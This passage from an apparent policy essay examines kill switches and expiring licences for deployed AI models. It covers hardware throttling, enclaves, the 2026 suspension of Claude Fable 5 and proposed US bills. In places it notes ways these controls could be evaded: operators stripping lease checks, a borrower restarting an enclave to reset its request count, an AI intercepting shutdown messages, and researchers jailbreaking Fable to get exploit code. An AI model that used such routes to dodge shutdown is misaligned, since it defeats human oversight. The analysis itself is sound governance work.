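Suppose the hypothetical nine-state project runs its model at 20 sites, with the 13-hour licences and hourly renewals of the earlier examples. Suppose also that each site's connection to the signing machines fails once every 30 days, for two hours on average. By the earlier formula, a given site would halt by accident about 0.03 times a year, and one of the 20 would halt about every 20 months. Users might hardly notice the loss of one site. A long fault in the signing machines would be far worse, because all 20 sites would stop within about an hour of each other.

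Staggered expiry times would help a deployed service, though they do little for a training run. Suppose each licence lasts 24 hours and each copy renews every 12 hours, with the renewal times spread evenly. If the signatures stop, every copy has between 12 and 24 hours left, so the whole service runs for another 12 hours and then shrinks steadily to nothing over the next 12. The longest overrun is still 24 hours, but users lose the service gradually instead of all at once.

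A licence for a set amount of computing suits a deployment less well than a training run, because it runs out faster when more people use the service. An allowance that lasts a week at normal demand would last three and a half days if demand doubled, so the service could stop when demand is highest. A licence with an end date avoids this, provided the chip has a reliable clock.

### Chips, keys and hosted services

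A lease on a deployed model can apply to the chips, the key that unlocks the weights, or the hosted service through which users reach the model.

| The lease is on | What ends at expiry | What the lease cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | All work on that chip, apart from any uses the licence always allows | The same model on chips without a licence check |
| The key to the weights | New copies, and restarts of old ones | Copies already running on readable weights |
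| The hosted service | Users' access, for everyone or for chosen accounts | The operator's own use, and copies held elsewhere |

Withholding the key affects a deployment more than a training run, because operators often restart copies to update software or match demand. If restarts came at random and each copy ran for ten days on average, about half the copies would still be running a week after the key service stopped releasing keys. An operator determined to keep the service running would avoid restarting them.

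A lease on the hosted service can be the most selective, because the service's software identifies which customer sent each request and can cut off one account without affecting the rest. But the operator could remove the lease check, as with training software.

None of these leases can stop a model from running on someone else's ordinary machine if that machine holds a readable copy of the weights. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that nearly all AI models run in third-party data centres, where disconnecting the user or closing the site is enough to shut them off. Shutting down a model on the customer's own equipment is harder, because it takes remote access to the device and a customer who doesn't tamper with it.

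### A model lent to an untrusted host

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, and the start-up Mithril Security built a demonstration of how an owner might keep control of a model on someone else's equipment. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an "AI custodian" that owns a powerful model and an "AI borrower" that wants to run it but that the custodian does not trust with the weights.

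The custodian packages the model to run inside an enclave, a sealed part of an Intel processor in the borrower's data centre. The borrower can send requests to the model but can't read its weights. The enclave reports how much computing the borrower has used and contains an off-switch that the borrower can't remove.

The announcement does not specify what happens if the borrower disconnects the machine. If the enclave keeps working until a shutdown message arrives, the off-switch, like any stop order, fails when the message can't get through. The custodian could turn the arrangement into a lease by having the enclave answer, say, 100,000 requests and then stop until it receives a signed licence for more. Counting requests would also avoid relying on the borrower's clock. But the enclave would have to keep the count through a restart, or the borrower could restart it to get another 100,000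 requests.

The two organisations warned that the demonstration was not necessarily ready for use, because it ran on general-purpose processors, which are slow for AI, and because some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures. Speed is now less of a problem, since newer protected hardware adds little to the computation needed to run a model. Hardware attacks are a more serious problem when the borrower keeps the machine in its own building and can attack it for as long as it likes.

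The Future of Life Institute suggests that a country such as the United States could lend advanced models to its allies in this way. The ally's data would stay confidential and the American weights secret, but the ally would depend on a service that one foreign government could end. Users outside the United States experienced something like this in June 2026.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

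Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls in a letter to the company's chief executive, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

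According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 PM and gave no details of the security concern. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models anywhere. The company had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it cut off all users worldwide.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones could do the same. It had an obvious interest in that result, but it listed the models so others could check.

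Anthropic said the order recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Mondaq noted that the order cut off the United Kingdom without warning. The harm was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available and Fable was only three days old, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Removing a model that businesses had used for a year would probably do much more damage.

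The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it removed the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those companies to restore it.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's letter ending the controls cited the company's promise to work with the government on standards for future models. They also note doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate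 access to an AI model.

The letter stopped the service quickly because Anthropic ran it and obeyed. A 13-hour lease would have taken longer. But once the order was in force, users had to go without the models until the government acted, and it had no deadline for deciding. An end date could have limited the suspension just as it limits a permission. If the order had lapsed after seven days unless the Commerce Department renewed it and gave reasons, the department would have had to justify the suspension twice in those 18 days.

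A lease would not protect the other eight governments in the nine-state project from an order like this, because the host could still tell a company on its territory to stop. Sites in other countries could continue only if they had their own copies of the encrypted weights and an operator not subject to US government orders.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a paper by Princeton engineers, proposes a milder measure, circuits that slow an AI chip while it is working. A language model first reads the whole request, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer piece by piece, spending much of the time waiting for data from memory. The engineers looked for ways to restrict the chip's access to data, because altering the parts that do the arithmetic would cost more and disturb other programs.

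They ran the main calculations of a language model on a detailed software simulation of Nvidia's A100 chip. They changed one setting at a time, either cutting a resource to as little as an eighth of its normal level or lengthening a delay to as much as eight times normal. They chose four of the ten candidates, most of which involve the cache, a store of recently used data on the chip. The table gives the loss of speed at the strictest setting.

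| Restriction | Loss of speed when reading the request | Loss of speed when writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer wait for data from the cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer replies from the cache | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to the memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

How much a task slows depends heavily on the choice of restriction. Suppose a model normally takes one second to read a request and nine to write the answer. The whole task would take about 14 seconds instead of ten with the smaller cache, and about 46 with the longer wait. An authority would need at least two of the circuits to slow both reading and writing.

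The slowdown takes full effect within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. The paper converts the upper figure to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second it is about 0.057 milliseconds. Either is quick enough. Each circuit adds at most about 10,000 one-bit memory cells, which is negligible on such a chip.

The engineers also simulated six ordinary programs, for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing. The restrictions slowed most of them far less than the language model, but switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. Limiting access to the memory inside each core also slowed one scientific program noticeably. These results all come from simulation, so the figures for a finished chip could differ, and the engineers expect them to vary between chip generations.

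The paper allows a signed message from a trusted authority to trigger the slowdown but acknowledges that a person or an AI model might try to intercept the message. An expired licence could trigger the slowdown instead.

In a busy service, slower chips also leave some requests unanswered. If a service normally uses 60 percent of its capacity and its chips drop to a fifth of their speed, it can handle only a third of its usual requests. The queue of unanswered requests would keep growing, so the operator would need a list of users to serve first, such as hospitals.

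Many users would probably prefer an older model at full speed to the newest one at a fifth of the speed. Anthropic's customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8 while Fable was off. The nine states could give the previous model its own lease with a different end date, and let chips without a licence for the new model keep running the old one. This would not help if the governments' objection applied to both models.

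### A lease that ends in stages

The nine states could combine these measures to close a deployment in four steps. In this example, the 28-day mandate described earlier comes up for a vote on day 21, and the vote fails. The last two columns show how much time and computing each step adds to the overrun, with computing measured in hours at full speed.

| Stage | Days | What happens | Time added | Computing added |
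|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 21 to 24 | Users learn the closing date | None | None |
| No new users | 24 to 28 | Existing users keep full service | None | None |
| Reduced speed | 28 to 30 | The chips run at a fifth of normal speed | 48 hours | 9.6 hours |
| Stop | From 30 | The chips shut down | About 10 minutes | Almost none |

The first two stages add nothing to the overrun because they use the week left on the mandate. Only the slow stage runs past the mandate's end. It adds two days, so the overrun grows from 7–28 days to 9–30 days, plus the shutdown time. If the project waited until day 28 to start the warning, the stages would add nine days instead of two.

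A chip can slow down and stop by itself, but the ban on new users depends on the operator's software because the chip can't distinguish new customers from existing ones. An operator that ignored the ban could sign up more customers during those four days, but it couldn't postpone the stop.

In an emergency, four governments would switch off their signing machines without waiting for a vote, and the 13-hour licences would run out. A slow stage could be useful here too, because the halt might be an accident. The project could shorten the licences to 11 hours, then let the chips run at a fifth of their speed for another ten. Ten slow hours use as much computing as two at full speed, so the chips could do no more work after the last renewal than under a 13-hour licence. With hourly renewals, a delay would slow the service after ten hours and stop it after 20, whereas under 13-hour licences it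 would stop after 12.

The longest overrun would rise from 13 hours to 21, and for some dangers the length of the overrun matters more than the amount of computing done. Ten thousand chips at a fifth of their speed can do as much as 2,000 at full speed, which is plenty for a cyberattack. Each licence could therefore state whether the chip should slow down or stop when the licence expires. If a licence that let the chip slow down first needed six signatures, any four worried governments could insist on one that made it stop immediately.

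### Kill-switch bills in the US Congress

American lawmakers responded to the incidents of 2026 by proposing stop orders. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end all access to it, or suspend particular accounts and patterns of use.

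The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a "covered incident". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* explains that this includes a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. According to PRIA, an unofficial tracker of legislation, a company that received an order would have to preserve the weights, confirm that it had complied and, where practicable, notify affected users.

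Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and are offered to others. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

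Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States, but companies would decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A third bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

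| Arrangement | Who can decide on a halt | If nobody decides | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or the Homeland Security Secretary after an incident | The service continues | The company |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The service continues | The company |
| Frontier Act | The Commerce Secretary | Development continues | The company |
| Lease renewed by six of nine states | Any four governments | The service ends at expiry | The chips |

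All three bills rely on the company to halt its own system, so much depends on the penalty for refusing. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The maximum fine would far exceed the revenue of the smallest system the act covers, which earns about $1.4 million a day. But the owner of a system earning $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, could pay the fine and still keep more than half of the revenue. The fine alone might not be enough to make a large company obey, though the company would have other reasons to do so, such as its government contracts and its reputation.

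The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident. If the department learned of the danger only from that report, an order could come more than two weeks late. A lease could end a service without an incident or a report, although it could also end one that had done no harm.

None of these bills was close to becoming law in the autumn of 2026. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported a day earlier that no Senate AI bill had a timetable for a vote. Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. He wanted it passed before the Congress ended in early January, when unfinished bills lapse.

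### The case against a shutdown power

Paul told the Senate that an open-ended requirement could reach every part of the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The cost and revenue limits in Lieu's bill partly address this concern, since they would exempt most small developers. But a small company's prescription software may rely on a large model that the bill covers, and the software would fail when that model stopped. Such users would benefit more from notice and an older model to fall back on than from an exemption.

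Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a shutdown power would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately to solve cyber intrusions. The Fable order is some evidence against him, because the government shut down a hosted model with one letter. But nobody was using Fable in a known attack at the time, and an intrusion may be over before any official hears of it, in which case a lease would be no quicker.

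Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop trying to do better. Lieu's bill would have the department set its requirements again every year, so the standard could rise. A lease would similarly let governments raise the standard at each renewal, provided they reviewed new evidence instead of just repeating the last approval.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the practical difficulties of cutting off an AI system. The system can be cut off at the chip, the data centre, the network or the software, and the developer may not control that point. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and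 how to reach them. They also need a way to check that it worked. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, with more collateral damage.

With a lease, nobody has to find the right person during an emergency, because the chips stop unless someone renews the lease. But the states have to decide how much will stop before they know what has gone wrong. A lease on whole chips would also stop unrelated work. A separate lease for each model or customer would be more precise, but it would rely more on the operator's software. The collateral damage that Feldgoise and colleagues describe therefore counts against leases at least as much as against stop orders.

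In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill answers all three questions, at least on paper. The objection is harder to answer for the order against Fable, which rested on a different law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an earlier Lawfare article by Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

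Under a lease, the rules would settle before the service opened who decides and what stops, but not when a halt is justified, because a government can withhold its signature for any reason or none. That freedom makes a lease hard to evade, but a hospital that lost its service would find an unexplained refusal as arbitrary as Lutnick's letter. The nine states could require any government that refused a renewal to publish its reasons within three days of the vote. The reasons would not have to satisfy the other states, and users would see them several days before the service ended.
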